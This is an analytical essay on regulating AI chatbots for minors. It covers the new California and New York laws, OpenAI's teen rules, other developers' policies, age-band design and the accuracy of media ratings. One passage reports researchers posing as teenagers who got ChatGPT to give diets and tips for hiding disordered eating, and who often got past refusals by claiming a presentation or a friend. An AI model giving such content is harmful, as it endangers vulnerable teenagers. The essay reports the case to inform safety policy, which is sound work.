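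Courts have split over social media too. In February 2026, a federal judge blocked a Virginia law that set daily time limits for minors, according to DLA Piper's *Virginia's social media time-limit law for minors blocked* (2026). In June, a judge in Nebraska blocked requirements for age checks and parental consent but left in place a dashboard that lets parents monitor a child's account, according to MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026). The same month, another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, ruled for Ohio on its law restricting minors' accounts. In *Moral Panic Beats First Amendment In Sixth Circuit's Ohio Social Media Ruling*, Masnick (2026) attributes that decision to moral panic. California's new chatbot law contains an age check and a default time limit much like Virginia's.

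### Regulating features instead of finished works

A rating statute, such as Britain's Video Recordings Act, controls the supply of a finished work. Lawmakers adapted this approach to websites by measuring how much of a site's content is harmful to minors, as Texas did with its one-third threshold. Neither method works for a chatbot, because it writes each reply on request, as Tech Policy Press' *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025) observed.

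California and New York instead regulate how a chatbot interacts with young users. Their laws apply to the company that runs the chatbot, for as long as the child keeps using it, and cover matters that film ratings don't, such as memory and flattery.

California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, passed its final Senate vote 39 to 0, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026. It replaces more limited duties that applied only when a company knew a user was a minor. The enacted text, printed in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires a company either to determine each user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for children. Most of the new duties begin on July 1, 2027.

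The law covers "companion chatbots", which it defines by their ability to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, even if nobody designed them for that. In *Adam's Law*, the lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026) expect this definition to include some general-purpose chatbots.

A phone app can get a user's age from the device. Another California law requires operating systems to collect an age when someone sets up an account and pass apps one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. In a web browser, where that signal may be missing, the company needs another method that meets the state's standard. According to Eichen and Leong, the attorney general's proposed rules would accept facial age estimation or identity documents but reject a birthdate the user types in.

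Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, a company must assess its risks to children and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The risks include physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, invasions of privacy and illegal discrimination. The assessment resembles the new rating that a re-edited film needs, except that the company assesses its own product. An outside auditor must check compliance by January 2029, or before launch if the product is released later, and every two years after that. A change that raises the risk to children requires an audit before release. The company pays the auditor but can't make the fee depend on the result. The public sees only a high-level summary, and the attorney general must show cause to obtain the full report.

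A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill too prescriptive, and a start-up group said the bill's costs would fall hardest on small companies, according to *SB 1119*, a California Assembly committee analysis. The final law exempts companies with under $500 million in annual revenue from the audits until 2032, but they must still follow the rules on how a chatbot treats a child.

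New York's law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, 2026, requires neither a risk assessment nor an audit. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" categories of feature and forbids a company to provide them unless it has checked that the user isn't a minor. In abbreviated form, a chatbot may not:

- suggest that it is a human or living character, or has human emotions
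- claim a personal or professional relationship with the user, or the role of an authority figure
- offer personal opinions or make emotional appeals, even when asked
- flatter the user
- bring up the user's emotions beyond a direct response to a prompt
- use health or personal information from an earlier session, or from more than twelve hours before
- deceive minors about being a machine without feelings
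- simulate companionship in other ways that the attorney general identifies by regulation
- promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse
- encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help
- put engagement ahead of its safety guardrails
- produce or facilitate sexually explicit material

The law covers nearly any system that holds an adaptive conversation. Customer service bots and tools for research or technical help are exempt only if they can't answer questions on other subjects. The law's text says it takes effect on January 1, 2027, but Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) noted that one news report gave June 1 instead and that a memo attached to the governor's approval might change the date.

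### One chatbot under both laws

Suppose a company runs a general chatbot that helps with homework and code, remembers earlier conversations, sends notifications and has a warm, chatty persona. The company has to comply with both states' laws by July 2027.

| User | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| A 15-year-old | Memory and notifications off, one hour per session and two hours a day, unless a linked parent changes these defaults; limits on romance, flattery and emotional reliance | All twelve kinds of feature off, and a parent can't turn them back on |
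| An adult whose age the company can't establish | A child's protections, with the defaults locked | The same restrictions as a 15-year-old |
| A verified adult | A suicide and self-harm protocol, and a notice that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might be misled | No restrictions from the new law |

The 15-year-old starts by asking the chatbot to play Mercutio for an English class. California's law allows this if the chatbot doesn't claim to be human. Playing Romeo would be riskier, because the company must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from simulating romantic interest in a child. New York's first category includes posing as a fictional human character, so a cautious company would have the model write Mercutio's lines as a script instead of speaking as him.

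The teenager then pastes in an essay and asks whether the chatbot likes it. In California the model can say yes, as long as the praise isn't excessive for the context. In New York it should probably say that the argument is clear but the second paragraph needs evidence, without presenting this as a personal opinion. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy nonprofit, who had such cases in mind when she asked where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Alito rejected the California game law as vague, so a challenger would probably make the same argument here.

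Later the teenager mentions feeling as bad as last week. In California, memory is off unless a parent has enabled it. By default, the teenager may not even be able to reopen last week's chat, because the law's exception for stored conversations applies only from age 16. But California's definition of memory excludes information needed to keep the child safe, so a company can keep a record that the user talked about suicide. New York's ban on using health information from earlier sessions has no such exception. Read literally, it could stop the model from connecting two warning signs a week apart. A company might argue that a separate safety classifier isn't a companion feature, but it would help if the attorney general settled that by regulation.

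If the company decides there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, California requires it either to alert a linked parent or to give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. The company must tell the child when it alerts a parent, and it can't send the alert if doing so risks serious harm to the child.

Suppose a 40-year-old programmer opens the same chatbot in a browser and declines the age check. The chatbot can still write code in either state. In New York, it won't remember personal details between sessions or say which design it prefers. In California, it will stop after an hour of continuous use or two hours in a day, and the programmer can't lift those limits unless they show they are an adult. The company could instead refuse access to people who decline the check.

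If the programmer uses a phone in California, they may not have to do anything, because the device reports that they are an adult. That signal may not be enough in New York if it is based on an age the owner typed in. Until the attorney general issues rules, a company there can rely on a user's own statement only if the user claims to be a minor. It must also offer more than one way to check age, including one that either doesn't require government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company.

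The Business Council (2026), a New York employers' group, objected that an earlier version of the bill effectively put all users, including adults, behind an age check. The signed law kept the age check but still leaves adults a usable chatbot. Much of what the law withholds, such as an opinion about politics or a conversation with a fictional character, is speech that both adults and minors have a constitutional right to receive, and *Free Speech Coalition* doesn't clearly support an age check for such speech.

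A verified adult gets the original product, although New York's older companion law may still require crisis protocols and reminders that the user is talking to AI. A 15-year-old whom the check mistakes for an adult gets the same product. In New York the company would probably not be liable, because the law defines a covered minor as someone the company actually knows to be under 18. A company that uses a permitted check and gets the wrong answer seems to lack that knowledge.

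The two laws also treat occasional failures differently. California requires "reasonable measures" to prevent most of the listed behavior, so a company with good safeguards may still comply if its model occasionally breaks a rule. New York forbids providing a feature that produces barred output "at any point" in an interaction. A company could argue that one stray compliment isn't a design feature, but under that wording it might lose.

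New York's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data, along with any algorithm trained on it. The law doesn't define whether violations are counted per reply, per user or per day. California's penalties are up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, so a negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could cost $50 million. California also lets a child who suffers actual harm, or a parent, sue over most of the rules about the chatbot's behavior, while in New York only the attorney general can enforce the law.

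### Federal bills and the states' lawsuit

In Congress, a bipartisan group of senators led by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal has proposed the GUARD Act. According to *Ban AI chatbots for children*, a Washington Examiner opinion article that supports the bill, it would make chatbot companies verify ages and penalize them for letting minors in. The version introduced in October 2025 would bar minors only from AI companions, meaning chatbots designed to simulate friendship, emotional interaction or therapy. A company whose general chatbot didn't fit that definition would have to check every user's age but could keep its teenage users.

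The CHATBOT Act would put minors' use of chatbots under their parents' supervision. According to the EFF, a digital rights group that opposes the bill, a child under 13 could use a chatbot only through a "family account". A teenager would need a parent's consent, and the company would have to offer that parent an account with alerts about attempts to get around the controls and a full record of the teenager's conversations. The EFF objects mainly that these records would attract hackers and litigants, and that a 17-year-old doesn't need a parent's permission to ask a librarian what they might ask a chatbot. The bill disclaims any requirement to verify ages, but its duties would apply whenever a company had reason to believe that a user was a minor, and the EFF expects companies to check everyone to avoid liability.

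The Nebraska ruling gives a rough idea of which parts of that bill are most vulnerable to legal challenge, since the judge let parental monitoring stand but blocked mandatory consent. Adam's Law is less intrusive. It sets protective defaults that a parent can change, and its controls give parents no general right to read transcripts.

States can also act without a chatbot statute. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults, Levy reported. The First Amendment doesn't protect false advertising, so such suits have a constitutional advantage when they concern a company's claims about its product. But they give developers less guidance on what to build, because a consumer protection law doesn't specify how a chatbot should answer a 15-year-old.

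### Rules in other countries

Other governments have more freedom to restrict speech to minors, but they also have trouble adapting laws written for stored content. The UK's Online Safety Act requires "highly effective" age checks on services that publish or allow pornography and certain other harmful material. Its regulator, Ofcom, has confirmed that the act applies to chatbots but conceded that it hadn't settled how the duties work in practice, according to Tech Policy Press. Parliament wrote the act mainly for search engines, pornography sites and services where users share material with each other, so a chatbot that only talks privately with one person can fall outside parts of it. In February 2026 the government announced that it would extend the act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Those duties wouldn't cover a chatbot that flatters a child or claims to be a friend, because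 that is usually legal.

The European Union's AI Act bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age in ways likely to cause significant harm. It also requires companies to tell people they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. It has no list of companion features like New York's. In November 2025 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, with access from 13 if parents consent. Member states have their own powers over pornography. France's media regulator can block sites that don't check ages, and Germany has long required age-check systems that its regulators approve.

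Australia has stayed closest to media ratings. Industry bodies wrote codes on age-restricted material, and the online safety regulator, eSafety, made them enforceable by registering them. Since March 2026 the codes have required age checks on chatbots that can produce material such as sexually explicit content, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million. They define much of the restricted material by the national classification categories that the Classification Board applies to films. Companies can therefore consult decades of decisions on sex and violence, but film categories offer little help with a chatbot that encourages a lonely child to keep talking.

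China's internet regulator published draft rules for humanlike AI services in December 2025. The draft would require a guardian's consent before a minor could use a chatbot for emotional companionship. Guardians could receive safety alerts, see summaries of the child's use, block particular characters and set time limits. A provider that suspected a user was a minor would have to switch the account to a minors' mode and offer a way to appeal. Providers would also have to remind adults to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

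## Setting the age bands and writing the model's behavior for each

The new California and New York laws treat a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old almost identically, but older rating systems distinguish between them. A company that wants its chatbot to suit young users has to decide how many age bands to use, where each one ends, and what the model should do differently in each.

### Where existing systems draw their lines

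| System | Ages at which the rules or advice change |
|---|---|
| MPA films, US | 13 (advice to parents), 17 (R without an adult), 18 (NC-17) |
| BBFC films, UK | 12, 15, 18, with U and PG for milder films |
| ESRB games, US | 10, 13, 17, 18 |
| PEGI games, Europe | 3, 7, 12, 16, 18 |
| USK games, Germany | 6, 12, 16, 18 |
| Apple's App Store | 4, 9, 13, 16, 18 |
| UK children's data code | 6, 10, 13, 16, 18 |
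| California's device signal | 13, 16, 18 |
| ChatGPT | 13, 18 |

Google Play shows the local game rating, such as PEGI's in most of Europe, but Apple's iOS store and the PC store Steam don't use PEGI, according to PEGI (2026). The same game can therefore have different age labels on two phones in one household.

The UK children's data code, which covers how online services handle children's personal data, differs from the others because its age bands describe what children can usually understand at each stage rather than limit what they may use. The bands are 0 to 5, 6 to 9, 10 to 12, 13 to 15, and 16 and 17. A designer can learn from them, for example, that a 5-year-old may not be able to read a privacy notice.

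Every system has a line at 18 and another at 12 or 13, but the systems treat the years between differently. The lines mostly come from law and custom. The American film industry added PG-13 in 1984 after parents complained about violence in PG films such as *Gremlins*. Online services usually set their minimum age at 13 because a 1998 American privacy law requires a parent's consent before they collect personal data from younger children. That law doesn't establish that 13-year-olds are ready to talk to strangers or machines.

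### What developmental research supports

In a 2019 study, Icenogle and colleagues tested 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries, including China, Jordan, Kenya and Sweden. Their capacity for reasoning reached adult levels at around 16, but their psychosocial maturity, roughly the ability to restrain themselves and think ahead when emotions run high, did so only after 18. The researchers concluded that the law could reasonably set a lower age for decisions people make calmly and a higher one for decisions where emotion plays a large part.

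A chatbot policy could follow the same logic. On this evidence, there is little reason to treat a 16-year-old differently from an adult when the teenager asks how a bill becomes law, but more reason to do so when the teenager is quarrelling with a simulated boyfriend late at night.

*A canonical trajectory of executive function maturation from adolescence to adulthood* (Tervo-Clemmens, Calabro and colleagues, 2023) pooled four American datasets covering 10,766 people aged 8 to 35. They had done 17 tasks that test executive function, the skills people use to plan, hold information in mind and stop an automatic response. Performance improved quickly between 10 and 15 and slowly between 15 and 18, then leveled off between 18 and 20. A policy based only on this curve would draw most of its age lines before 15. The American film and game raters draw separate lines at 17 and 18, where the curve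 is nearly flat.

Children of the same age also vary a great deal. Between 10 and 15, accuracy in the pooled data rose by an average of 0.142 standard deviations a year, or about 0.7 in total (a standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread). If scores at each age follow a bell curve with a spread of about one standard deviation, a randomly chosen 10-year-old will beat a randomly chosen 15-year-old on a typical measure about three times in ten. Some of that is luck on the day, so the overlap in real ability is smaller, but no age cutoff would separate mature children from immature ones.

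Physical development doesn't separate them either. *Introducing an adolescent cognitive maturity index* followed 141 children through three rounds of tests between the ages of 11 and 18. Boys who were further into puberty than others their age had weaker self-control and took more risks. But in *Ultrasonic bone age fractionates cognitive abilities in adolescence*, teenagers with more mature skeletons had better working memory and faster processing than others their age, while verbal ability depended on calendar age.

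These studies measured abilities and didn't test whether a particular scene or reply harms a 14-year-old but not a 16-year-old. They support treating younger teenagers, older teenagers and adults somewhat differently, but they can't show whether an age limit should be 15 or 16. Raters use public opinion to decide that, which is one reason British and American raters could disagree so widely about the swearing in The King's Speech.

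### How game raters moved from content to features

A daily login bonus can keep a child playing even though it contains nothing violent or sexual. Germany's USK began to consider such features in 2023, and about one in three of the affected games got a higher rating, according to Lewis Silkin's *PEGI announces major update to age rating criteria* (2026). PEGI followed in June 2026. Better Internet for Kids noted that PEGI's labels and content descriptors had changed little in 23 years. PEGI now also asks publishers about purchases, paid random items, pressure to keep playing and communication between players, and their answers can raise a game's rating.

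The law firms Bird & Bird (*PEGI age rating classification update*) and Greenberg Traurig (*PEGI updates EU video game age rating system*) set out the new minimum age ratings.

| Feature of the game | Minimum PEGI rating |
|---|---|
| Rewards for logging in regularly | 7 |
| Penalties for staying away, such as lost progress | 12 |
| Offers limited by time or quantity | 12 |
| Paid random items, such as loot boxes | 16 by default, 18 in some cases |
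| Online chat with no blocking or reporting tools | 18 |
| Tradable blockchain items that players need in order to play | 18 |

These rules can give a game with mild content a much higher age rating. EA's FC football games have usually been rated 3, but future editions are expected to be rated 16 because of their virtual card packs, The Verge Today reported. Games that already have a rating keep it unless an update justifies a new one, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

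These rules are the nearest precedent for rating how a product behaves toward a child, and some have close counterparts in a chatbot. A "Why haven't you written today?" notification is much like a login reward, and a companion that acts hurt after two days of silence resembles a penalty for staying away. The chat rule is also useful because it depends on the safeguards as well as the risk. A game can avoid the automatic 18 by letting players block and report each other.

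Game features are easier to find than a chatbot's behaviors. A rater can confirm that a game sells loot boxes by opening its shop, but a companion chatbot might sound hurt in only one reply out of fifty, even though nobody designed it to. A game also gets one rating for all its players, so selling card packs raises the age rating of an entire football game. A chatbot company can instead turn a feature off for a 14-year-old and leave it on for an adult.

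The exact ages are still judgments. PEGI presents its new criteria as a response to the changing concerns of parents and governments, and the order of the minimum ages is easier to defend than the ages themselves. Punishing a child for staying away from a game seems worse than rewarding the child for coming back, but no experiment shows that the punishment becomes acceptable at 12.

### OpenAI's rules for users under 18

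OpenAI put its rules for teenagers in its Model Spec, which ranks instructions by authority. Some rules are fixed for everyone. At the next level down, called "system", OpenAI can vary the rules by characteristics such as the user's age, and neither users nor outside developers can override them (OpenAI, 2025). Users can change many of the defaults by asking. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing, but in principle a 15-year-old can't get past the rules for minors by asking.

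OpenAI's *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* explains why the company draws a line at 18. OpenAI wants to give adults as much freedom as possible without causing harm, so the model should help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide, but by default it shouldn't give instructions for suicide. For teenagers, the company ranks safety above privacy and freedom.

In December 2025 it turned that ranking into a set of principles for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments:

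- put teen safety first, even when this conflicts with other goals
- encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help
- treat teens like teens, without talking down to them or treating them as adults
- set clear expectations

Safety overrides the other aims when they conflict. If a 15-year-old wants help hiding an injury from a parent, respect for the teen's independence isn't enough reason for the model to help. The principle of treating teens like teens is harder to apply, because a tone that suits a 13-year-old may feel childish to a 17-year-old. The American Psychological Association, which reviewed an early draft, encouraged developers to be more protective of younger users, but the principles put everyone from 13 to 17 in one band.

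The model should take extra care when a conversation with a teenager involves suicide or self-harm, eating disorders or body image, drugs, dangerous activities, explicit material, romantic or sexual role-play, or requests to keep unsafe behavior secret. According to the summary in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the model should refuse to participate in self-harm, dangerous activities, substance misuse or efforts to conceal harm. It can still discuss these subjects, offer safer alternatives and suggest involving a parent or professional. If the danger is immediate, it should urge the teenager to contact emergency or crisis services.

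The rules also bar sexualized or violent "immersive" role-play, in which the model plays a character in the scene. Under that wording, a 14-year-old could get help writing a murder scene for a short story, but the model shouldn't play the murderer and threaten the teenager in the first person. This is similar to the distinction between depicting violence and involving the viewer in it, which film raters rarely need to make.

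The August 2026 revision extended the rules beyond role-play to how the model talks about itself in any conversation. Under OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the model should not use romantic language, encourage teenagers to depend on it emotionally, or imply that it is conscious or has feelings. It should also avoid terms of endearment, according to Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, said the model also shouldn't call itself a friend, as The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* reported.

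Adults have a weaker version of this protection. Since October 2025 the Model Spec has discouraged language that could add to any user's isolation or emotional reliance on the model. The teen rules are more specific, which makes some easier to enforce. A classifier can look for endearments or claims of sentience. Emotional dependence is harder to detect because it can build up over months of individually harmless replies.

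The specification restricts what the model claims about itself, but a setting in the product may work against this rule by letting teenagers make the model sound more affectionate. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky pointed out that teenagers can choose a friendly style and increase the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. They argue that a warm voice can affect a teenager emotionally whatever the model says about its own nature, though they hadn't yet tested this.

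### What surrounds the model in ChatGPT for Teens

ChatGPT turns on the teen experience for users who say they are 13 to 17 and for users OpenAI's software estimates are under 18. Adults whom the software mistakes for minors can verify their age, according to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Teens*.

Some of the teen protections are simple product settings. OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* compares the defaults for teenagers and adults. Teenagers don't see ads, though adults on the free and cheapest paid plans may. For teenagers, the company's Atlas browser hides explicit links in search results, and its video app, Sora, starts with infinite scroll off and doesn't recommend their accounts to adults. These protections should be among the most reliable because none of them requires the model to interpret a conversation. The default for health data is less cautious, since eligible American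 teenagers can connect Apple Health and supported medical records unless a linked parent turns the feature off.

Some interface features are meant to influence how teenagers use ChatGPT. Teenagers get more frequent reminders to take breaks, messages that ChatGPT is an AI, and warnings before they upload potentially sensitive images. In Study Mode, ChatGPT asks guiding questions and works through a problem step by step. Teenagers or parents can schedule hours when new chats start in that mode, and a reminder suggests it when someone seems to be taking a shortcut on homework.

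Media ratings have no counterpart to this, since an age label isn't meant to help a child learn more from a film. Jonas said randomized trials of Study Mode had shown gains but declined to give figures. Torney and Radesky object that the tools sometimes leave the teenager to choose between getting an answer and learning the method. A student with an assignment due at midnight will probably choose the answer.

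Prompts and classifiers handle the parts of a model's age rules that depend on meaning. OpenAI released six teen safety policies for other developers in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), covering graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals and behaviors, dangerous activities, romantic or violent role-play, and age-restricted goods. Each policy is written as a prompt for gpt-oss-safeguard, a freely available model that judges whether text breaks a written policy. A developer can change what the classifier blocks by editing the policy, much as a rating board might revise its guidelines.

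The published policies aren't a full copy of OpenAI's own safeguards. The company says even experienced teams struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules, and that poor definitions lead to gaps, uneven enforcement or overly broad filters. The six subjects didn't include dependence on the chatbot, but everyone.ai, a group that had advised on the policies, wrote its own initial policy on exclusivity and overreliance.

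Many of these protections can end at the same time, along with the link to a parent's account, when ChatGPT identifies an account holder as 18. Users can restore some of the protections. Film viewers who turn 18 gain access to a few more films, whereas ChatGPT users may find that a chatbot they have used for years starts to talk to them differently.

### What other developers allow

Anthropic's policy has one band of permitted users, people 18 and over, so a 17-year-old who follows the rules can't chat with its model, Claude. When OpenAI announced its teen principles in December 2025, Anthropic was rolling out ways to detect and disable minors' accounts, The Verge Today reported.

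In 2025, Google began to open its Gemini chatbot to children under 13 whose parents manage their Google accounts. In August 2026, it turned on Gemini in Google Classroom for schools from kindergarten through high school, according to Axios. A company with users that young needs rules for children who can barely read, which OpenAI's principles for ages 13 to 17 don't include.

Meta changed its rules in 2025 after criticism of its internal standards, which had permitted romantic interactions with children. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* reported that Meta deleted those passages and announced "temporary" measures. It would train its models to avoid sexual flirtation with minors and conversations that describe self-harm, and keep minors away from custom chatbots that other users designed for sexual role-play. In August 2026, a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its protections for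 teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, including those involving AI chatbots, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*.

Meta's interim rule, that the model should avoid the subject of self-harm, was simpler than OpenAI's. Avoiding the subject makes the model less likely to describe a dangerous method, but it may also fail a teenager who needs to talk. In its principles, OpenAI accepts more risk of a bad reply so that the model can recognize distress and direct the teenager to help.

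xAI's terms of service have allowed 13- to 17-year-olds to use its Grok chatbot with a parent's permission. That makes the parent responsible for access, but a parent who gives permission still needs to know how the model will behave.

### One question from four users

Suppose four people ask a chatbot, "How can I lose weight fast?" The question is common and often innocent, but a bad answer can encourage an eating disorder. Altiorem's *Fake friend* summarizes a 2025 investigation in which ChatGPT gave researchers posing as teenagers calorie-restricted diets, lists of appetite-suppressing drugs and advice on hiding disordered eating. When it refused, the researchers could often get an answer by saying the information was for a presentation or a friend.

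OpenAI's usage policies prohibit promoting disordered eating to users of any age, according to ConnectSafely's *AI for youth shouldn't just be powerful, it must be safe*. So the model shouldn't give even adults tips on starving or purging. The user's age affects what else the model says.

The first user is 9. ChatGPT isn't meant for 9-year-olds, but many children that young use chatbots anyway. A good reply explains in a few short sentences that growing bodies need food, asks whether someone has said something about the child's body, and suggests talking to a parent or school nurse. It doesn't offer even a sensible diet, because a child that age shouldn't manage their own weight. When doctors treat a heavy 9-year-old, they often aim to keep the child's weight steady as the child grows taller.

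The model should give a 14-year-old a fuller explanation, including that much of the weight lost quickly is water and that eating too little during puberty can interfere with growth and bone health. It can talk about regular meals, sleep and enjoyable exercise, and ask what prompted the question. If the teenager mentions skipping meals or vomiting, the model should turn the conversation to getting help. If they have connected Apple Health, the model may also have their weight, which could help it spot a danger but could also make a harmful plan more convincing.

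The 17-year-old might be a wrestler with a weigh-in on Saturday. They can probably follow the same explanation of energy balance as an adult, and may buy their own lunch or see a doctor alone. The model can explain why dehydration is dangerous and help the wrestler raise the problem with a coach, but it still shouldn't design a crash diet.

The model can give an adult numbers for weight loss. Health agencies commonly suggest losing about half a kilogram to a kilogram a week, and the model can help plan meals around a moderate calorie deficit. It can explain which prescription drugs might be worth discussing with a doctor. Before it helps with anything more aggressive, it should ask about pregnancy, diabetes and past eating disorders.

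| Part of the reply | Age 9 | Age 14 | Age 17 | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal calorie target or fasting plan | No | No | No | Yes, within safe limits |
| Weight-loss drugs | No | Basic facts, no doses | Basic facts, no doses | Options to discuss with a doctor |
| Suggestion to involve someone else | Always a parent or nurse | A trusted adult or doctor | A doctor or coach, where useful | A doctor, for medical risks |
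| Response to signs of an eating disorder | Support and urgent adult help | Support and routes to care | Support and routes to care | Support and routes to care |

A developer could turn part of this into a rule: *Don't give a user under 18 a personal calorie target, a fasting plan or a dose of a weight-loss drug, whatever reason the user gives.* Two reviewers would usually agree on whether a reply had broken it. Under the last clause, the excuse about a presentation wouldn't change the model's answer. The word "personal" still allows the model to tell a biology student how many calories teenagers need on average.

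The rule would still have gaps. A user could ask about an imaginary 15-year-old girl with the user's own height and weight. The developer would need to add examples of replies that do and don't count as personal, then revise them as users found new ways to word their requests.

Other differences are hard to put into a rule. A rule can easily require a follow-up question, but the same question asked every time will start to sound like a form. No rule can state exactly when a 14-year-old sounds frightened or when an explanation becomes condescending to a 17-year-old. The developer can train the model on examples of good replies and have people judge the results, but must accept that the judges will sometimes disagree.

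Age also isn't always the most important fact about the user. A 19-year-old recovering from anorexia needs more protection from calorie targets than most healthy 17-year-olds do. A good specification would therefore make the adult reply more cautious when there are signs of risk, so that users don't lose a safeguard they still need when they move into the adult age band.

### Two bands or many

In the weight-loss example, nearly all the firm prohibitions that change after age 13 change at 18. The replies for a 14-year-old and a 17-year-old differ mainly in detail, tone and how much they rely on other adults, so for this question, a single teen rule with guidance to adjust the explanation would work almost as well as two rules.

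Two bands, teen and adult, are also easier to apply. Suppose the errors in an age estimate follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two years. With a single cutoff at 18, the estimate would correctly place a user aged fifteen and a half in the teen band about 89 percent of the time. With additional cutoffs at 13 and 16, it would place that user in the correct band, 13 to 15, only 49 percent of the time. The extra mistakes would usually be less serious, since many of these users would get the rules for 16- and 17-year-olds. The chance of getting the adult product would stay at about 11 percent.

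Each band also needs its own tests. The Youth AI Safety Institute used more than 4,000 prompts to assess one teen mode, and a developer that split that mode at 16 would have to repeat much of the work. Research on safeguards already lags behind the risks. Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, reviewed 100 studies of AI and young people and found that for most risks, countermeasures had only been proposed. Developers and researchers had built few countermeasures and evaluated even fewer.

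The strongest argument for more bands is that one band from 13 to 17 covers too much development. A rule strict enough for a 13-year-old may frustrate a 17-year-old so much that they lie about their age and lose every protection. A looser rule suits the 17-year-old but protects the 13-year-old too little. With a single cutoff, the chatbot's behavior also changes sharply on one birthday.

A company can get much of the benefit of extra bands by assigning ages to particular behaviors, as PEGI does with game features. Factual health information could be available to all teenagers, with more memory of past conversations from 16 and romantic role-play only from 18. This would fit the developmental evidence better than changing all the rules every two or three years, because the higher ages would apply to behaviors that raise concerns about emotion or dependence. California's device signal already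 separates 13- to 15-year-olds from 16- and 17-year-olds, so a company could apply the age-16 limit on phones without asking for a birthdate.

A company that admits children under 13 needs a separate specification for them. A 9-year-old may not understand that the chatbot isn't a person, even if it says so repeatedly, and may be unable to act on advice to call a crisis line. The reply to that child about weight loss depends on a parent or nurse taking over, and stricter filters on a teen product wouldn't bring in either.

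## Applying age standards consistently and labeling them honestly

A rule against giving teenagers personal calorie targets only works if whoever applies it judges similar cases alike. Parents also need a label that accurately describes what the rules allow. Film, game and television raters have dealt with both problems for decades, and outside researchers have checked their work. The researchers found labels that omit content, raters who disagree with parents, and standards that loosen over the years. The same title can also get very different age ratings in different countries. Only some of these problems are raters' mistakes, and different problems need different remedies.

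### Content missing from the label

Playing a game is the most direct way to check its label. For *Content and Ratings of Teen-Rated Video Games*, Haninger and Thompson (2004) randomly chose 80 of the 396 titles rated Teen on the main American consoles by April 2001. The 80 titles contained 81 games, and they played each game for at least an hour. In 39 of the games, or 48 percent, they found content that could have warranted a descriptor missing from the label.

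| Content | Games where the researchers saw it | Of those, games with a matching descriptor |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | 79 | 77 |
| Blood | 34 | 22 |
| Sexual themes | 22 | 16 |
| Profanity | 22 | 14 |
| Alcohol, tobacco or other drugs | 12 | 1 |

The labels were reliable about violence, which nearly every game contained, but almost useless about alcohol and drugs. The researchers played each game for only an hour, so they may have undercounted content that appears later. In seven games, they never reached the content that the label warned about.

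The ESRB doesn't intend its descriptors as a full inventory, and a glass of wine in one scene may not have affected a game's Teen rating. The 48 percent therefore measures incomplete disclosure rather than incorrect age ratings. But a parent who reads "violence" and sees no mention of drugs will probably assume the game has none.

The Harvard Gazette (2006) reported that Thompson's team later checked a random quarter of the 147 games rated Mature for the consoles of the time and found unlisted content in 81 percent of the games it checked. Those omissions seem less serious, since parents can already see from the rating that the game is for people 17 and over.

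Television did worse when its descriptors were new. *A Validity Test of Movie, Television, and Video-Game Ratings* (Walsh and Gentile, 2001) cites a 1998 study by Kunkel and colleagues, who found that about eight in ten shows with violent or sexual behavior lacked the V or S descriptor that the industry's guidelines called for. NBC, one of the largest networks, refused to use the descriptors.

A descriptor can also be accurate but tell parents very little. The publisher THQ sold two PC versions of *The Incredibles*, one rated Everyone and the other Teen, and both labels mentioned only "cartoon violence", according to Live Science's *Sex, Violence & Gore*. Descriptors still seem worth keeping. Rauh reported that Jenkins and colleagues, in a 2005 study of films, concluded that descriptors indicated violent content better than age ratings did.

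### Agreement beyond chance

Raters who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they pay no attention. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for agreement expected by chance.

Suppose two raters judge the same 200 works. Each passes 160 of them, or 80 percent, and they agree on 170, or 85 percent. If they had decided at random with the same pass rates, both would have passed 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of the works and both would have rejected 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent. Chance alone would therefore produce 68 percent agreement. Kappa compares the agreement they achieved above that level with the most they could have achieved:

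(0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.53

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. These two raters agree on 85 percent of the works, but the second passed 15 of the 40 that the first rejected.

The Teen-rated games show how large the correction for chance agreement can be. On alcohol, tobacco and drugs, the labels matched what the researchers saw in at most 70 of the 81 games, or 86 percent. But in 69 of those 70, the researchers saw no such content and the label had no descriptor for it. After correcting for chance, agreement as measured by kappa is no more than 0.13.

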